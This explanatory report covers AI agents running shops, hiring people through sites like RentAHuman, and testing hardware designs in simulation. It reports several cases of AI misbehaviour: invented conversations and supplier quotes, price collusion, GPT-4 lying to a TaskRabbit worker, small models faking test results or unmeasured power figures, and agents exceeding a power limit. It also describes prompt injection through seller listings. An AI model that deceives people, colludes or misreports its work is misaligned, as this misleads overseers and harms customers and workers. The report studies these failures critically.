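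The net worth of the shop run by an agent called Claudius fell from roughly $1,000 to about $770, according to Inc. Claudius caused one of the steepest drops by buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them at a loss. It also quoted prices without looking up its costs, turned down $100 for a six-pack of drinks that normally cost $15, and told some customers to pay into the wrong account. Staff talked it into discounts and free items over the office chat, and The Decoder notes that it never kept to better prices for long. It also made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist.

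A second post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

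When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering, a change Anthropic considers one of the most effective improvements. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. An agent ordering electronic parts could follow the same rule and check current stock before promising a delivery date.

A second agent worked less well as a check on the first. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. A purchasing agent and a reviewer built on the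 same model could likewise overlook the same unsuitable part.

The second phase does not show which change produced the profits. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the trial, and its staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. People also kept intervening. The two agents were ready to agree on buying 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for its manager. Claudius then announced that a staff member was the new chief executive.

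Anthropic next handed the shop to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters tried to defeat it. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, they persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Reporters who want free goods are a harder test than ordinary customers, but a dishonest supplier has just as much reason to manipulate the agent.

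Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. An agent ordering microcontrollers could make the same mistake if it cannot check which parts are already in stock.

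In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some people the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus paid $2.45 less on average than Haiku for the same items; the median price was $12. Opus also sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated their deals about equally fair with either model. A company may also not notice that its agent pays too much unless someone compares the orders with other quotes.

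### Vending-Bench and the real businesses

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation, where it can repeat the same task with different models. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company's founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Individual tasks such as restocking were simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. This deterioration matters for hardware work because an agent may have to keep track of an order for weeks.

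The second version lasts a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, $11,182, in an August comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Vending Times says the figure comes from a contest between machines, but Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a Bulgarian commentary, says it comes from the ordinary test with a single machine. If it does come from the ordinary test, it is about 18% of the human estimate, which is only a calculation of what a good strategy could earn.

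During the contest, the models could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Pogled.info also reports that Opus 5 ignored customers' refund requests and invented quotes from rival suppliers to bargain for lower prices. The commentary is a weak source for these details. If they are right, a high balance can partly reflect conduct that would cause a real company to lose suppliers or be sued.

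Newer benchmarks cover online shops, a supermarket and groups of vending machines. One of them, *AutoVend* (2026), points out that an agent's final balance reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. Two agents could finish with the same balance but need different corrections, because one overpaid its suppliers and the other bought stock that nobody wanted.

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to open and run a shop there, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the goods, found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. People still signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

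Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and the shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day. If this meant sales, the estimate was optimistic, because rent alone is about $250 a day, leaving about $250 for wages and stock. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

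Luna also dismissed an employee for lateness after forgetting the policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). An agent that forgot why it had rejected a supplier could later order from the same one. A list of approved suppliers enforced by ordinary software would not depend on the agent's memory.

The Stockholm café had a better start. Business had boomed two weeks after opening, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, customers may have come partly out of curiosity, and good sales can hide bad purchasing for a while. Losses are also hard to interpret, since a new shop with an expensive lease might lose money under a human manager too. Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they run the shop to find out what agents can and cannot handle. The specific mistakes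 are therefore better evidence about purchasing than either business's profit or loss.

### False listings and planted text

An AI agent that buys parts learns about them mostly from text the seller wrote. A dishonest seller can list a counterfeit sensor under a genuine part number, claim stock that does not exist or describe an unsuitable part as an exact replacement. People fall for such listings too, but an agent may be more exposed if it compares dozens of offers and chooses the cheapest without checking why it costs half as much as the others.

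Prompt injection is the planting of text that a language model may treat as an instruction. This can happen on a web page because the model receives the user's instructions and the page's contents as one body of text. A product description might tell purchasing agents to ignore other offers or to order a larger quantity, and the seller can hide that line from human visitors. Anthropic's account of Project Deal includes prompt injection among the risks of trade between agents, although the experiment did not test it.

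Project Vend provides indirect evidence, because staff and reporters misled the agent in conversation, usually by inventing facts or pressing for favours, rather than by planting text on a supplier's page. Anthropic suspects that many of the agent's problems arose because its training to be helpful made it act more like a friend than a trader. A model with that tendency might also accept a supplier's claim that a cheaper part is equivalent.

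Signed mandates stop only part of this. If planted text leads an agent to a merchant outside the user's list, or to an order above the limit, the checks should reject the purchase. A false listing from an approved merchant would pass, because the merchant's signature confirms the offer, not that the goods are genuine. The agent or a person has to catch it by comparing the listing with the manufacturer's data sheet and list of authorised distributors. Mandates also do not govern what an agent sends by email. An attacker could use a web page to persuade the agent to send the logger's design files "for a better quote", and so obtain the whole design without any payment.

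## Directing people to build and test

When the sensor, coin cell and bare board for the temperature logger arrive, someone has to solder the parts, load the firmware and take measurements. An agent that controls no machines needs a person to do this. It must find someone with suitable skills and tools, write instructions, answer questions, check the result from photographs or readings, and pay the person. It can do all of this through ordinary software and phone calls, which is how Luna, the shop agent in San Francisco, hired its painters.

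An amateur needs more detailed instructions than a technician. "Solder the battery holder to the board" is enough for a technician, and Diode's engineers could fill gaps in Claude's directions from their own experience. An amateur also needs to know which way round the holder goes, how long to keep the iron on the pad and what a good joint looks like. The agent should also tell the worker when to stop. For example, if a chip gets hot when the worker connects the board to a computer, the worker should unplug the board and report back before trying to load the firmware.

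### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a language model hiring a person dates from 2023. During a test of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. Cox relayed a short description of the test in an early report for Vice, and that description ended with the worker supplying the answer the model had asked for. The full exchange, in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that people helped the model a good deal and that it did not reach its goal.

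The researchers chose the task and prompted the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what the screen showed.

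The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within minutes. But logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that plan with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the website showed a second puzzle. The worker then asked the model whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then lied to the worker, which nobody had prompted it to do.

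The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the model left a five-star review and a tip before it returned to the login page, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the test there. Such delays would also affect hardware work, since a person may take minutes or hours to reply while a programming tool or a web session times out. The lie would matter more in hardware work, because a worker who thinks the client has handled the same board may trust a claim that the board is safe to connect.

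### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website built for AI agents to hire people. It opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside services. According to the company's developer instructions, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can open an account with only a name and an email address. It can search for people by skill and hourly rate, message them, post a task (which the site calls a bounty) and accept applicants. One task can have up to 500 places.

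An agent that needs the logger soldered could agree terms with one worker and then create a task with a price, a deadline and a description of what counts as finished. On a standard account, the site returns a payment page, and the agent's human operator pays. A third party then holds the money in escrow until the work meets the agreed conditions. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the client also pays an 18% fee, so a $50 soldering job costs $59. Larger business accounts can pay after the work is done. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* also lists payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and spending controls on the agent's wallet.

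The worker sends proof, and the agent or its operator approves it and releases the money. If neither responds, the site pays the worker automatically. In the company's example, a task due on 1 April pays out on 3 April. Before the payout, the agent can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the site's staff decide.

Answering questions may be slower than this arrangement suggests. The site emails workers about new messages, but sends each worker at most one such email every four hours. Suppose an agent sends the soldering instructions and notices ten minutes later that it gave the wrong orientation for the battery holder. The correction would appear on the worker's account page without another email, and the worker could finish the board before seeing it.

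### Many workers and few tasks

People signed up for RentAHuman much faster than anyone posted work. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site had 303 active listings on 20 February 2026 and claimed 539,000 registered workers, or roughly 1,800 workers for each listing. Its home page showed 12,049 bounties. That figure probably counts places for workers across all listings since the launch, because one listing can have many places. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter, treats a similar figure as the number of tasks agents had posted. Even if every place had gone to a different person, only about 2% of the registered workers would have had a job.

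A later count covers more of the market. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected every listing that searches returned on 31 May 2026 and removed advertisements and offers of service, leaving 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman. Clients had already cancelled 404 of them, slightly more than half. Two smaller websites with the same idea were almost empty. The listings do not show how many people did the work or were paid for it.

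RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026 but did not give the number of completed tasks. Clubic, which found more than 800,000 profiles, likewise notes that there is no figure for how many people have actually been paid. The hourly rates on the profiles are what workers ask for, so they don't show what workers earn.

Reporters who looked for work in the site's first weeks had little success. In Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*, the writer applied to describe the taste of cheese and had not been hired when the article appeared. According to Banyan Hill, a WIRED reporter applied for several tasks, earned nothing and found that the card payout did not work. At the time, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid. These were two short trials, and some workers have since completed jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez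 Colomé, 2026) describes a person in Budapest who held a sign for two hours for $70, and another in Porto who earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall and filming it.

### Who sets the tasks

The idea for the Budapest sign came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the website, although the sign read "An AI hired me for this job". RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. YeckehZaare's count is consistent with this. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labeled "human", 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 "other". Nobody has verified the labels, which come from the clients or the site.

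Banyan Hill gives a much higher share for February, when about 32% of 303 listings arrived through a programming interface or an agent protocol. The newsletter concludes that agents started about a third of the jobs. But a person can write a short program to post through the same interface, and an agent can use the website through a browser, so how a listing arrived is poor evidence of who thought of the task. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a similarly ambiguous case from the launch, when an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign about being paid by an AI. The Decoder thought the whole site was probably a gimmick.

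Three quarters of the listings with an agent label required the worker to act in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis for a later study, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and 30 of them were field research. None of these counts can show whether an agent decided for itself that it needed a measurement, commissioned it and used the answer in the next design, as a hardware loop would require.

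The company has since moved towards larger projects. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, the company describes collecting data for AI and robotics firms and experimenting with a laundromat managed by an AI. It says these projects show how agents hire workers and recover from failures, but gives no figures for either. At least some of the data collection is not open to ordinary agents. According to Pkg Stats, the ongoing programmes belong to a special partner arrangement that the company deliberately left out of the agents' interface, and workers join them through the company's website.

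Liteplo says the jobs are basic for now because the company focuses on tasks anyone can do. API Evangelist lists hardware setup and product testing among the available jobs, which are closer to what the temperature logger needs. Soldering a small sensor still takes more skill than photographing a shop, and an agent hiring from a general pool of workers would have to find out who can do it.

### Wrong instructions and a house without power

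An amateur who follows wrong instructions can damage more than the device. Samuel Beek, who does not call himself a hardware person, followed ChatGPT's wiring instructions to build an electric door opener and blew every fuse in his house. According to *They Built the ‘Cursor for Hardware.’ Now, Anthropic Wants In*, the chatbot had confused wet and dry connections. A dry contact is a switch with no voltage of its own, while a wet contact supplies power. Wiring one as the other can send current into a part that cannot handle it.

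An electrician would probably have asked which type the door opener had before connecting anything. Beek had no reason to ask, and the chatbot could not see the terminals. An agent can reduce this risk by asking for a photo of the part's label and looking up the model before giving any wiring steps. It can also refuse to direct an amateur on anything connected to the mains.

After the accident, Beek started Schematik, a program that takes a description of a gadget and suggests parts and a wiring plan. According to AI Directory, it is also meant to guide the user through assembly, and the company has raised $4.6 million. The instructions that blew the fuses came from ChatGPT, so the accident isn't evidence about Schematik's quality. It does show why a separate wiring check is useful, since a program that knows each terminal's voltage can reject a dangerous connection even if the language model's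 instructions sound confident.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on how much language models help beginners with practical work in general comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. Of these participants, 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

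The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is well within chance. The result does not rule out a real benefit, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, which was about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

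Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners succeeded alone, about 28 would succeed with a language model, with an interval from 15 to 52. Participants with language models also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

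Models seem to help beginners more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks were different, so the gap between the two results is only a rough guide to how much harder physical work is.

Part of the explanation may be that text conveys some practical skills badly. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some hand movements and visual judgements better from a demonstration. Similarly, a beginner at soldering can read that the solder should flow onto both the pad and the pin, and still not recognise a joint where it has stuck to only one. An agent directing such a person might do better to send a short video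 than a longer paragraph.

The trial also supports another explanation, that beginners cannot tell when the model is wrong. The models often named unsuitable materials for one of the tasks. Participants who used the models made their first requests sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as participants without the models. An amateur given a wrong part number would have the same trouble spotting the error. In the trial, heavier users of the models did not succeed significantly more often on the one task where the researchers could examine this.

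These results describe the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only partway through the trial, and the models used in the 2026 hardware projects are all newer. Newer models may name the right materials more often and read photographs better, so the 1.42 estimate could be too low for current systems. It is uncertain by how much, because more accurate answers do not improve a beginner's manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do.

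The participants also chose when to ask for help, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. An agent in charge of a build could require a photograph of each completed step before giving the next instruction, but the trial did not test this. It also left out buying materials and setting up a workplace, which an agent would have to organise to build a device from scratch.

### Checking work from a distance

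A sharp photograph of the logger's board can show a missing part, a chip turned the wrong way or a blob of solder joining two pins, but the agent needs measurements to tell whether a joint conducts properly or how much current the board draws. Even a truthfully reported measurement can mislead if the instructions for taking it were vague.

Suppose the logger draws 0.010 milliamperes while it sleeps and 12 milliamperes when it wakes for two seconds every ten minutes. The bursts add 12 × 2 ÷ 600 = 0.040 milliamperes to the average, for a total of about 0.050. That is twice the budget, so the coin cell would last six months instead of a year. If a worker photographs the multimeter between bursts, the photo will show 0.010 milliamperes, and the agent will pass a board that should fail. The instructions should therefore ask for the average current over at least one full cycle, measured with an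 instrument that can record the bursts.

Clients on RentAHuman mostly request simpler proof than this. In YeckehZaare's sample, 58% of the tasks required written confirmation, 37% a photograph and 27% a video. Written confirmation is weak evidence for a hardware test, since a worker who skipped a measurement can type a plausible number. A photograph is better, though it may show another board or an earlier day. The agent can ask the worker to photograph the board next to a handwritten code, or program the firmware to send its serial number and readings straight to a computer so nobody has to copy them.

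Asking for more proof also puts a greater burden on the worker. Clients asked for evidence of identity in 31% of the tasks and of location in 11%. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 by how much it required workers to prove or expose, and 56% scored 4 or 5. YeckehZaare devised the scale and no workers have tested it, but the concern applies to hardware tasks too. A video of someone soldering at a kitchen table can reveal their home and family, even if a close-up of the board would have been enough. Workers may also have legal rights over such recordings.

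The agent has to finish its checks before the escrow pays out, which in the company's example happens two days after the deadline. It cannot wait a year to see whether the coin cell lasts, so it must rely on the measured current. If the reading is too high and the agent opens a dispute, the site's staff will have to decide whether the worker soldered the board badly or followed the instructions and built a faulty design.

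## Learning from failed builds

When a device fails its test, the agent must use a reading, a photograph or a video to work out what to change. It usually tries the new design in a simulator first, because a real test requires another build and often another wait for parts. What the agent learns from a failure therefore depends partly on how closely the simulator matches the real object.

### What a simulated pass is worth

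A simulator calculates how an object would behave if the simulator's model of it were correct. A SPICE simulation, for example, won't reveal a badly soldered joint, because its model of the circuit doesn't include the solder. Simulation still saves work. Zhou and colleagues report that rehearsing builds in JARVIS's digital twin caught defects before they could waste a board.

An agent can exploit a simulator's mistakes just by trying many designs and keeping the ones that pass. If the simulator gives rubber tyres too much grip, some robots will climb the simulated ramp only because of the extra grip, and these will slide back down a real ramp.

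The sim-to-real gap measures how often this happens. It is the probability that a design fails when built, given that it passed in simulation:

gap = Pr(fails when built | passed in simulation)

If 20 designs pass simulation and 5 of them fail when somebody builds them, the gap is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. The gap does not count good designs that the simulator rejects, so a very strict simulator could have a small gap and still be of little use.

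### Fifteen passes and no crossings

RoboBuilder gives the most detailed measurement of this gap for machines that agents design. Nehme and colleagues gave the agents a stock of about 3,000 toy-brick-compatible pieces of 132 types, including gears, wheels, motors and battery boxes. A design was a list of pieces with their positions and connections, plus a program of timed motor commands. The robots had no sensors, so they could not correct their course.

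The ten obstacles were a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each had three levels of difficulty. To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright for five seconds. It also had to succeed when it started one millimetre off-centre and when its commands came 50 milliseconds late.

The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts, and estimates where there was no data. Fifteen of the agents' early designs passed in this simulator. The researchers built all fifteen and ran them 44 times. In this small sample, none crossed the real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears lifted away from each other and loads shifted on slopes.

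### How an agent corrected the simulator

Nehme and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 improve the simulator before the main experiment. The agent first asked for simple bench measurements, which people carried out. In one, they tilted a course board until a brick began to slide, at 23 degrees. The tangent of that angle is the coefficient of friction, so the simulator could use a value of 0.42.

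Another measurement was of friction pins, which hold two beams at an angle. In the simulator, a pin had resisted up to 24.5 newton-millimetres of torque before turning, but a real pin held only about 4.5. An arm that stayed up in simulation could therefore fold under less than a fifth of the expected load.

The agent also compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs. It could resolve some differences by changing a value already in the simulator, but others came from effects the simulator lacked. In one video, the battery box fell off on a steep ramp, so the agent added joints to the simulator that come apart under too much force. In another, a motor whined while the wheels stood still, so the agent added gears that slip.

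The agent kept a change only if the simulator then matched both the training videos and a separate set of validation videos. The final simulator correctly predicted the outcome of 35 of the 38 labelled runs, including nine of the ten in the validation set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent had used the validation runs to help decide which changes to keep. A fairer test is how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of robots built after the agent adjusted it.

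### How many passes held

Four agents then designed new robots for all 30 combinations of obstacle and level. They ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had 30 simulations per task. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a custom 3D-printed part. The researchers built every design that passed and gave it up to three tries on the real course. At least one try had to succeed.

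| Level | Tasks, all four agents | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The gap had fallen from 100% to 34%, although the two figures come from different designs. The gap was much wider on the hardest obstacles, probably because a robot that barely gets over a high wall has little margin for a loose joint. At level 3 the agents passed 48% of the tasks in simulation, but only 20% ended with a robot that crossed the real obstacle.

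A more accurate physics simulation would not prevent all the remaining failures. Some robots failed because the person who built them had made one side slightly different from the other or had fitted the gears too tightly, and a simulation of the intended design includes neither mistake. The researchers did not build the designs that failed in simulation, so nobody knows how many of them would have worked.

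Still, the agents owed much of their success to simulation. A single call to a model, with no simulator to check the result, passed at most two of the 30 tasks. Random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates earlier designs, passed none with the same number of simulations as the agents. They mostly produced vehicles on wheels or treads and lacked the agents' prior knowledge of booms, legs and cord grippers. Nehme and colleagues caution that stronger search methods may exist.

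In total, the agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots, many of them attempts at lighter or faster versions that nobody built. People built 135 robots by hand in about 240 hours. Of these, 26 were for correcting the simulator, 87 were designs for single obstacles, four were designs for all the obstacles and 18 were redesigns. The 66% refers only to 86 of the 87 single-obstacle robots. It excludes a lighter version that the researchers had filmed by mistake for a task its agent had not passed.

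### One robot through the repair loop

Each robot that failed at level 1 or 2 went back to the agent that had designed it. For the level-2 bumps, Opus 5.5 had designed a robot with spoked wheels. It crossed the row of round ridges easily in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge.

The agent received the videos and tools for viewing them beside the simulation at matching times. Before changing anything, it had to write down where the two runs diverged, which part was involved and whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the build. Diagnosing the failure first makes it harder for an agent to pick an explanation to suit a redesign it already has.

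Opus 5.5 concluded that the simulator gave hard plastic too much grip on the ridges, and lowered the coefficient of friction from 0.387 to 0.30. Under the rules, a correction could include at most two changed values, one new value and 150 lines of code. The original robot also had to fail in the corrected simulator the same way it had on video. It did, with its wheels spinning against the ridge.

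The agent then designed a new robot with whegs, sets of rotating legs that work like wheels. Worm gears drove the whegs, reducing their speed but increasing their turning force. The redesign had to pass the usual simulation and then at least three of five more with random changes in motor speed, motor force and starting position. If an agent could not determine a value from the video, it could give a range for the five simulations to draw from. The researchers built the new robot, and it crossed the bumps.

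One round of this loop reduced the failures at the two easier levels from 18 to 5. The share of simulated passes that held on the real course rose from 49 of 67 (73%) to 62 of 67 (93%). In four of the five remaining failures, the redesign also failed. In the fifth, the agent found no design that passed the extra simulations.

After a failed build, the agents usually changed more than the motor program. If a robot had failed partway across, the agent usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven new machines crossed. If a robot had barely started, the agent usually adjusted the same machine, which worked in five of seven cases.

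The 93% measures recovery from known failures. The agents had seen how each robot failed on a particular course, and the researchers tested the redesign on the same course. Agents designing a new robot for a new obstacle would not have this advantage. Nobody ran the loop at level 3, where most of the passing designs had failed.

Nehme and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to redesign after watching the failure. But they did not separately measure the effects of the video, the corrected simulator, the additional simulations and the fresh build, so it is unclear which helped most. They also built each design only once, so a careless build could explain some of the original failures.

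Each correction to the simulator came from one failed robot, and nobody checked it against the videos of the others. The same problem could arise with the temperature logger. If one board draws too much current because of dirt between two pins, an agent might conclude that the sensor needs more power than its data sheet states. The revised model would match the measurement, and the agent would replace a good sensor. Measuring a second board before changing the model would probably expose the mistake.

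### One robot for every obstacle

The agents did much worse when a single machine had to meet every requirement. Each agent could solve nine or ten of the level-1 obstacles with separate robots. It then had 300 simulations to design one robot for all ten. The robot had a single 3D-printed structure but used a different motor program for each course. On the real courses, the robots by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each crossed six obstacles, GPT-6 Astra's crossed five and Sonnet 5.5's crossed two.

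The obstacles require conflicting designs. Bumps require a high chassis, the bridge requires a narrow one, and the rope requires a light robot that can hang from above. None of the four robots had all of these features. Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's robots each crossed one more obstacle in reality than in the official simulation, which confirms that the simulator sometimes rejects designs that work.

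Splitting the work among several agents helped somewhat. Ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle, and another agent merged their robots into one. In the best versions, three of the four models reached seven obstacles in simulation. But each version ran only once, and an early one reduced Opus 5.5's score from five obstacles to two.

The agents also ignored how long their robots took to build, which no task had asked them to consider. The median robot that passed had 114 pieces, about 2.6 times as many as the passing robot with the fewest pieces on the same task. At a measured 43 seconds per piece, it would take about 80 minutes to assemble. Pieces already in place would also block access for about 20 later ones.

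The 43-second figure comes from one robot of 125 pieces, so the project's total of 240 hours is an estimate. That total includes half an hour for each robot on each course for repairs, resetting the course and filming. Robots with fewer pieces crossed the real courses more often, but this doesn't prove that extra pieces caused failures, because harder obstacles may require larger robots. Limiting the number of pieces or the assembly time in the request would at least give the agent a reason to remove pieces the robot doesn't need.

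### Firmware in simulation

Simulation works much better for firmware. A data sheet specifies how a digital sensor responds to each command, but no data sheet gives the friction between a particular tyre and a particular board. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual test bench that relies on this predictability. The bench runs the same compiled file that a person would load onto the board and connects it to models of 41 sensors, displays and other components.

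When they also tested a sample of firmware on physical boards, the two results agreed in 98.3% of cases. This suggests that an agent can find many firmware bugs before anyone orders a board. The figure isn't directly comparable with RoboBuilder's 66%, because it counts agreement on failures as well as passes.

To find bugs that a compiler misses, the agent still has to run the firmware and change its inputs. Zhao and colleagues gave eight models 598 programming tasks. When the models had only a compiler to check their work, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when run. In one task, the firmware had to switch a sensor between ultraviolet and visible light. The agent set a wrong bit, so the sensor never measured ultraviolet and the program reported zero, which is a normal reading indoors. The agent found the bug only after it set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500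 and the program still reported zero.

The temperature logger could have the same kind of bug. If its firmware mishandles negative numbers, the logger will show a believable 21 °C on the workbench but record nonsense below freezing. An agent with a virtual sensor can set the temperature to −5 °C and see the error at once. On a real bench, a person would have to put the sensor in a freezer, and would do so only if the test plan included that step.

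Letting the agents read the program's output without changing the inputs hardly helped. They fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke 6.1% that had been correct. When they could also change sensor values, press buttons and inspect the components, they passed 89.1% of the tasks.

### Results that nobody measured

For wireless devices, an agent needs a physical test bench, because several devices have to match in frequency, timing and data format. A backscatter tag, for example, sends data by reflecting another device's radio signal. If its timer is off by half a percent, its firmware compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects every packet. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find such faults on a bench with radios, a tag and measuring instruments.

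Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted four tasks twice. The tasks ranged in difficulty from transmitting a plain radio signal to making a tag whose packets a commercial receiver would accept. In one attempt, the model had the attached hardware and a programming agent's ordinary tools. In the other, it worked through LoopHIL, which adds tested commands for each device, expert notes and summarised measurements. LoopHIL also runs a fixed series of checks, stops at the first failure and identifies the device that is probably at fault.

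The models completed 19 of 24 runs (79%) with LoopHIL and 13 of 24 (54%) without it. On the hardest task, five of the six models succeeded with LoopHIL and only one succeeded without it. No model failed a task with LoopHIL that it had completed without it. Since the models had access to the hardware in both conditions, the difference reflects the combined effect of the tools, notes and checks. Each model ran each task only once per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

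Some models reported success on tasks they had not completed. Shah and colleagues counted seven such claims without LoopHIL and four with it. All came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which made them in 11 of their 16 runs. These models wrote the expected answer into the program, gave a value that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software.

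The researchers caught these claims because they checked the agents' reports independently. They decoded the recorded radio signals with their own software, confirmed that a radio had made each recording and, on the hardest task, compared the agent's log with the receiver's output. Without these checks, LoopHIL would still have scored higher, with 23 of 24 apparent successes (96%) against 20 of 24 (83%), but the smallest models would have looked almost as capable as the largest.

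Agents also made false reports when the researchers added an energy-saving goal to the hardest task. Five of the six runs that measured the tag's power reduced it, by between 19% and 96%, and the tags still sent valid data. In three other runs the agent reported power figures that nobody had measured, and in one it claimed a saving although the power had gone up. The extra goal also made the main task harder. With LoopHIL, only one of the six models now completed it, because the extra steps took time and each power-saving change could upset the tag's timing.

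An agent testing the temperature logger could likewise report a plausible average current of 0.024 milliamperes, just within the budget, without ever starting the meter. To rule this out, the meter could save its readings where the agent cannot edit them, and a separate program could calculate the average.

Agents without LoopHIL also exceeded the test's power limit. When asked to transmit a plain signal at a set power, they transmitted up to about 19 decibels too strongly, or roughly 80 times the requested power. LoopHIL checks each command's power against the limit beforehand and refuses any that would exceed it, so every run that used it transmitted at the right level.

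### Choosing the next trial

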